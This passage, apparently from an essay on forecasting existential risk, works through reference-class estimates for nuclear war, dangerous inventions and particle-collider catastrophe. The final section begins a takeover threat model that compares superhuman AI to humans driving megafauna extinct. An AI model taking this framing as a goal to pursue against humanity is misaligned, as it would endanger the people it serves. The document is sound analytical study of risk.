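where each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. Hellman took the first two numbers from history. He counted three possible triggering events: the Cuban crisis, President Reagan's threat of a new naval blockade of Cuba, and NATO's plans for missile defence in Eastern Europe. This gave a rate of 0.06 per year, and since one of the three became a full crisis, he set P(crisis) at 0.33. There is no record for the last two steps, so he used a range of 0.1 to 0.5 for each. The lowest and highest results are

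0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.02% per year

0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.5% per year

All of this 25-fold range comes from the two steps without a record. Baum and colleagues argue that the historical numbers should have had ranges too, because Hellman could easily have counted one triggering event or five, but the number of triggering events cancels out. Three events in about 50 years, one of which became a crisis, amount to one crisis in 50 years. If Hellman had counted six events, the rate of events would have doubled and the chance that each became a crisis would have halved. The historical numbers are uncertain mainly because there was only one crisis, and one crisis in 50 years is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any rate from about 0.05% to 11% per year.

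Hellman suggests estimating the missing steps from related cases, as engineers could have done for the supersonic airliner Concorde. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, but its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of Concorde's tyre failures had punctured a fuel tank. Engineers could have used data from other aircraft to estimate how often a leak leads to a fire and a fire to a crash. In the fatal accident, a tyre failure punctured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire before the plane crashed.

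Concorde's engineers had records of many flights, but related cases are much scarcer for nuclear war. Hellman considers 25% a reasonable chance that the B-59 crew would have used the torpedo, if the reports are correct, because one of the two officers involved wanted to fire it. For a 1999 confrontation between NATO and Russian troops in Kosovo, he starts from 50%, because an American general gave a risky order and a British general refused to carry it out. Each number comes from a sample of two people.

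In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) uses a simpler argument to estimate the risk of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% per year, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%. He considers 10% too high because humanity would probably not have survived 60 years of it. He considers 0.1% too low because it would mean current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a nuclear war. The upper limit follows from the record, but the lower one rests on an intuition shared by most of the roughly 1,000 people Hellman informally polled. A record of 60 or 70 years is too short to confirm that intuition.

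In 2013 Barrett, Baum and Hostetler modelled a different route to nuclear war, in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is retaliation. In the American system, an alarm first leads to a missile display conference. If officials take the alarm seriously, they call a threat assessment conference, the stage they reached in 1979, and then a missile attack conference, which includes a briefing for the president. The model multiplies the yearly number of alarms by the chance that an alarm passes each stage and the chance that the final conference ends in a launch. It treats alarms during a crisis separately from alarms in calm periods, since officials are more likely to believe an attack is under way when they already expect one. It also separates ordinary alarms from nuclear terrorism that looks like an attack by the other state.

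Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) reports a median result of a 0.9% chance per year of accidental war between the two countries, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold range. In a University of Cambridge article, Beard gives the lower end as 0.001%.

### Pooled estimates and surveys

The Rethink Priorities study by Luisa Rodriguez combines such models with surveys. It puts the annual chance of any nuclear war at 1.1% and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38%. Both figures match simple averages of the estimates it lists.

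| Estimate | Any nuclear war, per year | US–Russia war, per year |
|---|---|---|
| One nuclear war in 74 years | 1.4% | |
| 2005 survey, nuclear attack within ten years | 2.2% | |
| 2008 survey, nuclear war that kills at least 1 million | 0.39% | |
| Superforecasters, 2018 | 0.40% | 0.01% |
| Barrett and colleagues, accidental war | | 0.9% |
| 2015 survey of security experts | | 0.24% |
| Average | 1.1% | 0.38% |

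More than four-fifths of the 1.1% comes from the 1945 case and the 2005 survey. Rodriguez gives good reasons to doubt both, since no other country could retaliate in 1945 and the survey's ten-year period ended without an attack. Without them, the average is about 0.4%. The US–Russia figure depends heavily on the false-alarm model, and a geometric mean of the same three estimates would be 0.13%. Rodriguez warns that her results are "deceptively precise".

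The largest survey of nuclear experts, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) for the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answers were 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters, or about 0.25% and 0.05% per year. A sample of the American public gave 10%. These answers imply lower annual chances than Rodriguez's 1.1%, partly because they exclude smaller attacks.

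The experts did not expect the risk to stay constant. The median participant thought a war between Russia and NATO would triple it. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk.

Forecasts during a crisis can differ even within a few months. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists forecasts from the autumn of 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. In early October the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16% chance of a Russian nuclear detonation there within 12 months. In mid-November the company Good Judgment gave 5%. No detonation followed, but that was likely under either forecast, so the outcome does little to show which was better.

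### Why a longer list of near misses doesn't change the answer

A forecaster might hope to avoid surveys and guesses by using the near misses directly. Suppose a list contains 16 close calls between 1953 and 2022, a period of 69 years, and none of them led to war. The rule of succession, which adds one to the number of events and two to the number of trials, gives the chance of a close call in a given year as

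(16 + 1)/(69 + 2) = 17/71 ≈ 24%

It also gives the chance that a close call becomes a war. There have been 16 trials and no wars, so this is

(0 + 1)/(16 + 2) = 1/18 ≈ 5.6%

Multiplying the two gives a 1.3% chance of nuclear war per year. The result looks as though it draws on the history of the 16 incidents, but it hardly depends on them. For k close calls in n years, the calculation is

(k+1)/(n+2) × 1/(k+2) = (k+1)/(k+2) × 1/(n+2)

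The fraction (k+1)/(k+2) is close to 1 for any list of reasonable length, so the result is approximately 1/(n+2), which is what the rule gives for n years without a war and no information about near misses. The table keeps n at 69 and changes only the number of incidents.

| Close calls listed | Expected per year | Chance that each becomes war | Nuclear wars per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 50% | 0.7% |
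| 16 | 0.24 | 5.6% | 1.3% |
| 60 | 0.86 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 1,152 | 16 | 0.09% | 1.4% |

Each new incident raises the estimated frequency of close calls and lowers the estimated chance that one becomes a war, and the two changes almost exactly offset each other. Finding a thousand more false alarms would still leave the estimated risk of war at 1.4%. With a Jeffreys prior at both steps, the changes also cancel, and the estimate settles at about 0.7%.

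The list begins to matter only when someone judges how dangerous each incident was. If p is the chance that a particular incident would have led to war, adding up p for every incident gives the number of wars we should have expected, and dividing by the number of years gives a yearly rate. Suppose that 15 of the 16 incidents each had a 1% chance of leading to war and the last is the Cuban crisis. President Kennedy's lower estimate for that crisis was one in three, which gives a rate of

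(15 × 0.01 + 0.33)/69 ≈ 0.7% per year

Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the odds at one in 100, which gives an estimate of about 0.23%. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange". The estimate changes threefold depending on whose view of this one crisis is used.

The length of the list now matters too. With 59 incidents instead of 15, each at 1%, and Kennedy's estimate for Cuba, the rate is 1.3% per year. The increase depends entirely on assuming that the additional incidents were as dangerous as the original ones. An estimate that includes less serious incidents should also use a lower average probability per incident.

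### Luck or working safeguards

People who study the same near misses draw opposite conclusions from them. Robert McNamara, who was US defense secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, argued that humanity has been lucky. On this view, each near miss could have led to nuclear war, and if they keep happening, one eventually will. Others conclude that the safeguards work, because somebody or something kept each of the many alarms and crises from escalating to nuclear war.

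Some incidents fit the first reading better. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. Five of the six safety devices on one of them failed. In 1983 the satellite warning reached Petrov, and a different officer might have passed it on.

Others fit the second. In 1960 a new radar system in Greenland identified the rising Moon as a Soviet missile attack with "99.9 percent certainty". Officers dismissed the warning because no other evidence supported it and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was visiting New York. Rodriguez notes that in many reported false alarms, officials similarly checked other sensors and found nothing. She treats this as weak evidence that the checks may be good enough to prevent an accidental war.

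The absence of war gives some support to the second reading. If each of 16 incidents had a one-in-three chance of becoming a war, the chance of all 16 ending peacefully would be about 1 in 660. If each had a 1% chance, it would be 85%. So the typical near miss was probably much less dangerous than Kennedy believed the Cuban crisis was. But this argument applies to the average, and one or two incidents could still have come very close to war. Baum and colleagues would adjust the risk upwards for the anthropic shadow, but Thomas's objection to that adjustment applies to nuclear wars as much as to volcanoes.

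Better evidence would come from asking what would have happened in each incident if the check that stopped it had failed. In 1979, radar and satellites both contradicted the training tape, so one more mistake would probably not have led to a launch. In Petrov's case, the answer depends on what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, which Soviet records might help to establish. Safeguards deserve the credit for the absence of nuclear war if most incidents had several checks left, but luck does if many had none.

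The checks must also be independent of one another, especially during a crisis. Otherwise one problem can disable several of them, as an unnoticed laboratory infection prevents both treatment and quarantine. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile would hit Florida within minutes. They had seen a satellite while someone was running a test tape of an attack. The facility that should have told them about the satellite had been given other duties because of the crisis, and the radars that could have checked the report were not working. A safeguard that has worked a hundred times in calm periods may fail in a crisis, when it matters most.

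Counts of how many alarms reached each stage would also help. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) reports 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984, or about 144 a year. The dataset of Baum and colleagues mentions two threat assessment conferences in that period, one over the training tape and another in 1980 over a Soviet missile exercise. If those were the only ones, officials stopped more than 99% of alarms at the first stage. That would be good evidence about the first stage, but two cases are very little evidence of how often officials would stop an alarm at the next stage.

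Forecasters also need to know whether the safeguards have improved. Rodriguez found that the United States has upgraded its early-warning systems to classify and track objects better, which should reduce false alarms. But nuclear forces now rely more on digital technology, which makes them more vulnerable to cyberattack. Governments may keep recent incidents secret for decades, so a fall in known near misses is weak evidence of greater safety.

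### A ratio borrowed from industry

Another way to estimate the chance that a near miss escalates is to use data from industries where both near misses and accidents are common. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, an online essay, cites industrial research that found 50 to 100 near misses for every accident. It applies a ratio of 100 to 1 to an estimate of about one near miss a year that could have led to a global catastrophe, and concludes that such a catastrophe could happen in the next 50 to 100 years.

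Other surveys cited in the essay found 300, 600 or even 3,000 near misses per accident, depending on the industry and on what counted as a near miss. A commenter on the essay showed how much such differences change the estimated risk of nuclear winter, assuming that 63 years of each century would resemble the Cold War. The chance per century was 63% with one near miss in each of those years and 100 near misses per accident, but 0.21% with one near miss every ten years and 3,000 per accident. The higher figure is an expected 0.63 events per century, equivalent to about a 47% chance of at least one, which is still more than 200 times the lower figure.

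The table shows how many wars the ratio predicts under several definitions of a near miss, so we can test it against the nuclear record. The calculation assumes that wars would occur independently. The third row follows a suggestion in the essay's comments that the public knows of only one near miss in ten.

| Near misses counted | Number | Wars expected at 1 in 100 | Chance of no war | Chance of no war at 1 in 3,000 |
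|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents and false alarms in the dataset | 18 | 0.18 | 84% | 99% |
| All incidents in the dataset except the 1945 bombings | 59 | 0.59 | 55% | 98% |
| The same, if nine in ten are secret | 590 | 5.9 | 0.3% | 82% |
| False alarms from 1977 to 1984 | 1,152 | 11.5 | 0.001% | 68% |

A ratio of 100 near misses per war is compatible with the public list but not with the count of false alarms. One possible explanation is that ordinary false alarms are errors rather than near misses. The industrial research also found about 100 errors for every near miss, or 10,000 errors for every accident. If false alarms count as errors, the expected number of wars from 1,152 alarms is only about 0.1, and peace is unsurprising. But the research does not show which category a false alarm of nuclear attack belongs in, and counting it as a near miss makes the expected number of wars 100 times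 higher.

The essay suggests that if there were many more near misses than we know of, humanity has been very lucky to avoid nuclear war. The figures in the third row show why someone who trusts the ratio would think so. A simpler explanation is that nuclear near misses lead to disaster less often than industrial ones do. Factories have enough accidents to measure the ratio directly, but we can't do the same for nuclear war because we don't know its underlying rate, which the ratio was supposed to help us estimate.

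### From nuclear war to extinction

These estimates all concern the start of a war, and the incidents provide no evidence about what would follow. Progressive Hub's *The nuclear-armed states must eliminate their nuclear arsenals before they eliminate us* quotes a medical editorial warning that a large war between the United States and Russia could kill 200 million people or more in the near term. Smoke from burning cities could then block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter" that kills 5 to 6 billion. That would be by far the worst catastrophe in history, but about 2 billion people would still be alive.

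Arsenals have also shrunk. *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us* gives a total of 12,331 weapons, compared with a peak of 70,300 in 1986. A nuclear war now might therefore have different consequences from one during the Cold War, even if the chance of war had stayed the same.

Forecasters can only offer judgements about whether a nuclear war would lead to extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would require events that are either historically very improbable or entirely unprecedented, which creates "deep uncertainty". In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* concluded that nuclear war followed by global famine carries a "non-zero" risk of extinction this century. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that the commission had no historical record to model, so it relied on expert opinion and a 2022 forecasting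 tournament.

Estimates of the chance that a nuclear war would cause human extinction differ widely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed one in 1,000 in their rough calculation of human risk. Experts in the 2008 survey that Rodriguez cites gave yearly chances of 0.12% for a nuclear war that kills at least a billion people and 0.011% for one that causes extinction. These answers imply that about one in 11 wars of that size would kill everyone. The table combines the one-in-1,000 and one-in-11 figures, and an arbitrary value between them, with three estimates of the yearly risk of a major nuclear war.

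| Yearly risk of a major nuclear war | Extinction per century if 1 war in 1,000 causes it | If 1 in 100 | If 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (superforecasters, 2024) | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 0.25% (experts, 2024) | 0.025% | 0.25% | 2.3% |
| 1% (Hellman) | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

The three estimates of the risk of war differ by a factor of 20, and the final step widens the range to a factor of about 1,800. The estimates differ partly because they describe wars of different sizes. A war that kills 10 million people is less likely to cause extinction than one that kills a billion, so the bottom right figure makes most sense for someone who expects Hellman's full-scale war to be the larger kind. None of the figures includes a permanent collapse of civilisation that leaves survivors, which would also be an existential catastrophe. Estimating its probability would require another judgement about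 how well people could rebuild.

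## Earlier technologies that looked dangerous

Nuclear weapons also belong to a broader class of inventions that at some point seemed capable of ending humanity. Humanity has survived all of them so far. People who think a new technology is less dangerous than it looks often cite this record. It is some evidence for their view, because if such inventions usually caused extinction, we would not expect to have survived so many. The strength of this evidence depends on how many such inventions there were and on what the forecaster wants to predict.

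### An urn that may hold a fatal ball

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because a technology can't be un-invented. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black ones, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

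His main example is nuclear fission. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce, but nobody knew this when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933. If a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough, millions of people could have built a bomb, and the few who wanted to use one could have destroyed many cities.

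Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes far better at policing individuals and solving global problems. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in economic output lasting over a decade, so a black ball need not cause extinction. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe regard the hypothesis as an open question but think it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

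The record of past inventions can't settle whether the urn holds even one black ball. Suppose it holds 1,000 balls, one of them black, and we draw 80 at random. We would miss the black ball 92% of the time. If the urn had no black balls, all 80 draws would be harmless every time, so 80 harmless draws raise the odds that it has none, rather than one, by only about 9%. The draws are much better evidence about whether black balls are common. If one ball in ten were black, the chance of drawing 80 without finding one would be less than 1 in 5,000.

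### The risk from one more invention

In 2023 Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, turned the record into numbers, as one of several reference classes for the danger from superhuman AI. He went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story that ended in something like extinction. With a Jeffreys prior and n such inventions, none of which caused extinction, the chance that the next one will is

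0.5/(n+1)

He counted the inventions in three ways. The first counts each invention separately, and the second groups them into fairly distinct categories. For the third, he estimated the share of today's emerging technologies that face plausible claims of extinction risk, then used that share to work out how many past technologies he would have found threatening. The counts can be calculated from his results. For example, his lowest estimate, 0.61%, is 0.5/82, which corresponds to a count of 81.

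| What counts as one invention | Implied count | Extinction risk from the next one | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention | 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| Each broad category | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Past technologies, using today's share | About 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

The last column gives the risk per invention, q, at which (1−q)ⁿ = 0.01. If the risk were higher, the chance of surviving all the inventions would be below 1%.

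Freitas-Groff thinks the estimates in the third column should perhaps serve as upper bounds. The Jeffreys prior gives the first invention a 50% chance of causing extinction, and the calculation ignores everything else we know, including how long humanity has survived.

The estimates for single inventions and for categories look inconsistent, but they describe different things. With 81 inventions in 9 categories, the average category contains nine inventions. The Jeffreys formula for several future trials gives the risk from nine more single inventions as

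1 − √(81/90) ≈ 5.1%

which is almost the same as the 5.0% for one more category. A new category is more dangerous than a new invention because it brings several inventions with it.

### The risk over a century

For a forecast of the next century, the method of counting matters even less. Finer counting lowers the risk per invention but raises the number of inventions to expect. Suppose the n inventions on the list appeared at a steady pace over T years, and the same pace continues for another H years. The number still to come is then m = nH/T, and the Jeffreys formula becomes

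1 − √(n/(n+m)) = 1 − √(T/(T+H))

The count cancels, as the number of near misses did in the calculation for nuclear war. Laplace's rule gives approximately H/(T+H), which doesn't depend on the count either.

Freitas-Groff's figures allow a rough check. The estimates above are for extinction within 50 years of an invention. He also gives estimates for extinction within ten years, which imply 91 single inventions and 10 categories. The extra ones are presumably those that appeared between ten and 50 years ago. If so, ten threatening inventions and one new category appeared in 40 years, and a century at that pace would bring 25 inventions or 2.5 categories. The risk for the century is then

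single inventions: 1 − √(91/116) ≈ 11%

categories: 1 − √(10/12.5) ≈ 11%

What does matter is the length of the record. The table assumes a steady pace of invention from each starting date.

| Record begins with | Length in years | Jeffreys, next 100 years | Laplace, next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 10,000 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Gunpowder | About 1,000 | 5% | 9% |
| The Industrial Revolution | About 250 | 15% | 29% |
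| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 33% | 55% |

The bottom row matches the figures for 81 years without extinction. If inventions arrive at a steady pace, counting them is equivalent to counting years, and we still have to decide when the record should start. Counting inventions adds information only if the pace changes. If the next century brought 50 threatening inventions instead of 25, the 11% would rise to 20%.

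The cancellation also requires that the forecaster count past and future inventions by the same standard. Someone who counts 91 past inventions but only AI and synthetic biology as future threats gets a risk of about 1%, while someone who counts 10 past categories and 25 future inventions gets 47%. Such mistakes are easy to make because forecasters usually take past inventions from a history book and future ones from current worries.

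Freitas-Groff also estimates the chance that a major invention transforms the world as much as writing or the Industrial Revolution did. Such transformations have happened, so the prior matters less, but his estimates still range from 1.25% to 17.8% per invention. Most of that variation again comes from the choice of which inventions to count.

### Which inventions to include

Freitas-Groff calls his definition of a threatening invention subjective. He judged past inventions by whether he could now imagine a catastrophe, not by whether anyone feared one at the time. A stricter list might include only inventions that scientists assessed by calculating whether they could destroy the world. That list would include the first nuclear test, which the physicist Edward Teller worried might ignite the atmosphere, and particle colliders, but perhaps little else. With two cases, the formula gives 0.5/3,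 or 17%, for the next such invention.

The result also depends on whether the survival in question is that of a single society or of all humanity. Bostrom finds no clear case of a civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, but he mentions local societies that may have come close. In one account, the people of Easter Island and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde cut down their forests and then suffered environmental collapse. Other peoples fell to inventions made elsewhere, such as the ships and weapons that Europeans brought to the Americas and Australia. The reference class therefore includes some disasters if it counts societies separately, but none if it counts only humanity as a whole. The local cases are more numerous, but a society on one island has fewer resources and nowhere else to go.

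Some inventions may have turned out harmless because people feared them. Governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Treaties helped to limit nuclear weapons to nine states, and Szilard persuaded some physicists not to publish their work on fission. These cases are evidence of how dangerous a new technology will be when people take similar care, but not of whether people need to take care, because nobody knows what would have happened without the precautions. If precautions explain the outcome in four of the nine categories, only five remain as evidence of whether care is needed, and the estimated risk per category rises from 5.0% to 0.5/6, or 8.3%.

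Bostrom points out that if scientists had completely suppressed a dangerous discovery, it might be missing from the public record, and therefore from any list of technologies that once looked dangerous. The inventions we know about could therefore be safer, on average, than the full range of ideas people have had.

The most serious doubt is whether later inventions resemble earlier ones. The formula treats them as random draws from one urn, but inventors reach the easier ideas first. Most early inventions could not have killed everyone even in the worst case, so their harmlessness is weak evidence about engineered pathogens. But the world's population has also grown about a thousandfold in 10,000 years, and a large, widespread population is harder to wipe out. Growing destructive power seems more important, since a weapon that reaches everyone removes much of the protection of a large population.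 Forecasters who start the record with farming or gunpowder are therefore probably too optimistic.

### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders are an exception, because physicists found a far larger reference class for them than past inventions or experiments. A collider accelerates particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. Critics raised three fears about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. A collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. It might create a microscopic black hole that swallowed the planet. It might also trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state and the collapse spreads at the speed of light.

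Earlier colliders provide little reassurance. After 30 of them without a disaster, for instance, the Jeffreys formula would give a 1.6% chance that the next one destroys the Earth. Cosmic rays, the fast particles from space on which Hut and Rees based their safety argument, provide a much longer record. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimate how many have hit the Earth with at least the LHC's energy. They multiply the rate per square centimetre per second by the Earth's surface area and its age in seconds:

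(5 × 10⁻¹⁴) × (5 × 10¹⁸) × (1.4 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two largest detectors over its planned life. Cosmic rays striking the Earth have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) puts the number at about 600,000, and CERN's *The safety of the LHC* puts it at about a million.

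The Earth's record alone would not be enough. After 100,000 harmless programmes, Laplace's rule gives a risk of about 1 in 100,000 for the next one. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, that is an expected loss of 65,000 lives. However, the Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area and has been through about a billion programmes. Ellis and colleagues estimate that the stars in the visible universe have together been through 10³¹ programmes.

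In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle may be almost at rest and could stay on Earth. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates keeps moving and might pass harmlessly through the planet. The relevant reference class therefore includes only collisions whose products come to a stop.

Physicists looked for places where this happens. Electrically charged black holes would stop inside the Earth or the Sun. Neutral ones could pass through both, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them, and these stars still exist. For strangelets, one group considered cosmic rays that strike the Moon, which has no atmosphere to block them. Another considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where the products can move slowly enough to end up in new stars. The second group used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate a risk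 below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of running RHIC.

Such figures are only upper bounds, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out, and experts have misread them. The Moon group at first described its limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year as 10⁸ times lower than safety required. The physicist Adrian Kent objected, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, that a bound 10⁸ times higher would allow a high probability of destroying the Earth within five years. Kent was right, since such a bound would allow a risk of 20% per year, or 67% over five years. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, calls the errors in both groups' papers serious and says the papers understated the risk.

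### Correcting for the Earth's survival

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) objected to the cosmic-ray argument on the grounds that nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilised each region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive to consider the question would live in a region that had so far escaped. Ćirković and colleagues later raised the same objection.

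The other planets in the solar system and many very old stars have not turned into black holes or strange matter. This evidence avoids the selection bias in Earth's own survival, because we could have existed even if some of them had. It doesn't help with vacuum decay, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy us at the moment we saw it.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to limit the possible rate of vacuum decay. If decay happens on average once every τ years, a region of space survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, few regions last long, so most observers should live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that τ is long. They calculated with 99.9% confidence that τ is at least 1.1 billion years.

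They rounded this limit to one catastrophe per billion years. An earlier safety report had suggested that natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would, so the bound on the risk from colliders is

10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹² per year

In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent replies that the argument fails for most kinds of disaster. An asteroid or a strangelet cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet, so a high rate of such disasters would not favour planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom's extended version avoids much of this objection because it uses the formation date only for vacuum decay. Kent also disputes the factor of 1,000. Under sufficiently cautious assumptions, the same safety report supports a factor of only 10, which raises the bound to 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

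If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, the correction was unnecessary and the Earth's survival is good evidence. Either way, the bound on collider risk is extremely low if the reasoning behind it is sound.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Kent had already warned about that condition. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he wrote that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "far from negligible" when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, develop this point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

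P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the reported risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

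A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in an argument is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also note that the RHIC calculation based on exploding stars takes about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of error.

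Scientists at Los Alamos calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954, American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo test would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation rather than the one about igniting the atmosphere.

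An unknown flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than reported, but Ord and colleagues answer that a reported risk of one in a billion can fall only very slightly, while it could rise a great deal. To the objection that the same reasoning would forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil, they reply that nobody knows of any way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

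Several independent arguments can reduce the problem, since all of them would have to fail for the conclusion to be wrong. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three such arguments about microscopic black holes at the LHC. They argued that the black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, and that even stable neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars. If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. The arguments are not fully independent, because they share some physics and the same authors, but together they are much stronger than any one of them.

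The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), the risk if the safety argument fails. A forecaster can then no longer rely on the cosmic-ray evidence and must choose another reference class. One option is Freitas-Groff's range for threatening inventions, 0.61% to 6.3%. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, this gives a total risk between about 1 in 160,000 and 1 in 16,000. These figures are probably much too high for colliders, since a flaw in the argument would not make strangelets or stable black holes exist. But even 10³¹ natural experiments do not entirely remove the reference class problem, because the estimated risk if the physicists have made a mistake still depends on which cruder class the forecaster chooses.

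## Species displaced by more capable ones, as a guide to advanced AI

Superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking, would be another dangerous invention, but unlike a bomb or particle collider, it might make and carry out its own plans. People who worry about it therefore often compare it to a more capable species. Gorillas are stronger than we are, yet their survival now depends more on our decisions than on theirs. Bostrom argued that our fate would similarly depend on machines that surpassed us in general intelligence.

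AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* bases this comparison on the premise that humans dominate other animals, and have driven some of them extinct, mainly because of our superior cognitive abilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight".

In 2023 Freitas-Groff quantified the comparison in the same study in which he counted threatening inventions. He knew of no earlier attempt to estimate the danger from superhuman AI with reference classes. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, gave the study a second prize of $37,500 in an essay contest. His estimates assume that superhuman AI exists and cover its first ten years, its first 50 years or its whole lifetime.

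### From megafauna to a probability

Megafauna are large animals such as mammoths and giant kangaroos. Freitas-Groff cites research finding that about half of megafauna species, and 67% of megafauna genera, disappeared shortly after humans arrived. If superhuman AI affected us as humans affected a randomly chosen megafauna species, our chance of extinction would be about 50%.

He includes the 50% figure but also averages it over larger groups. There are eight living species of great ape, counting humans, and as far as he can tell the other seven have caused no extinctions. The average great ape species has therefore wiped out 50%/8, or 6.25%, of megafauna species. Dividing by the number of primate species, about 450, gives 0.11%. He also divides by the number of genera, which is four for great apes and 72 for primates.

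| Species or genera lost | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

He adds a class of invasive mammals, which suddenly bring new abilities into an ecosystem, though they may not be cleverer than the animals they meet. Each mammal predator that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores had no effect.

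### Humans or intelligent species

Freitas-Groff makes this division because a forecaster who looks only at humans has picked the one intelligent species that caused widespread extinction. Chimpanzees and gorillas arguably also belong in the class of "species much more intelligent than earlier ones".

The division amounts to a guess about how far AI would resemble humans. Let p be the probability that superhuman AI would affect us as humans affected megafauna, and suppose that otherwise it would be as harmless as the other apes. The risk of extinction is then

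p × 50%

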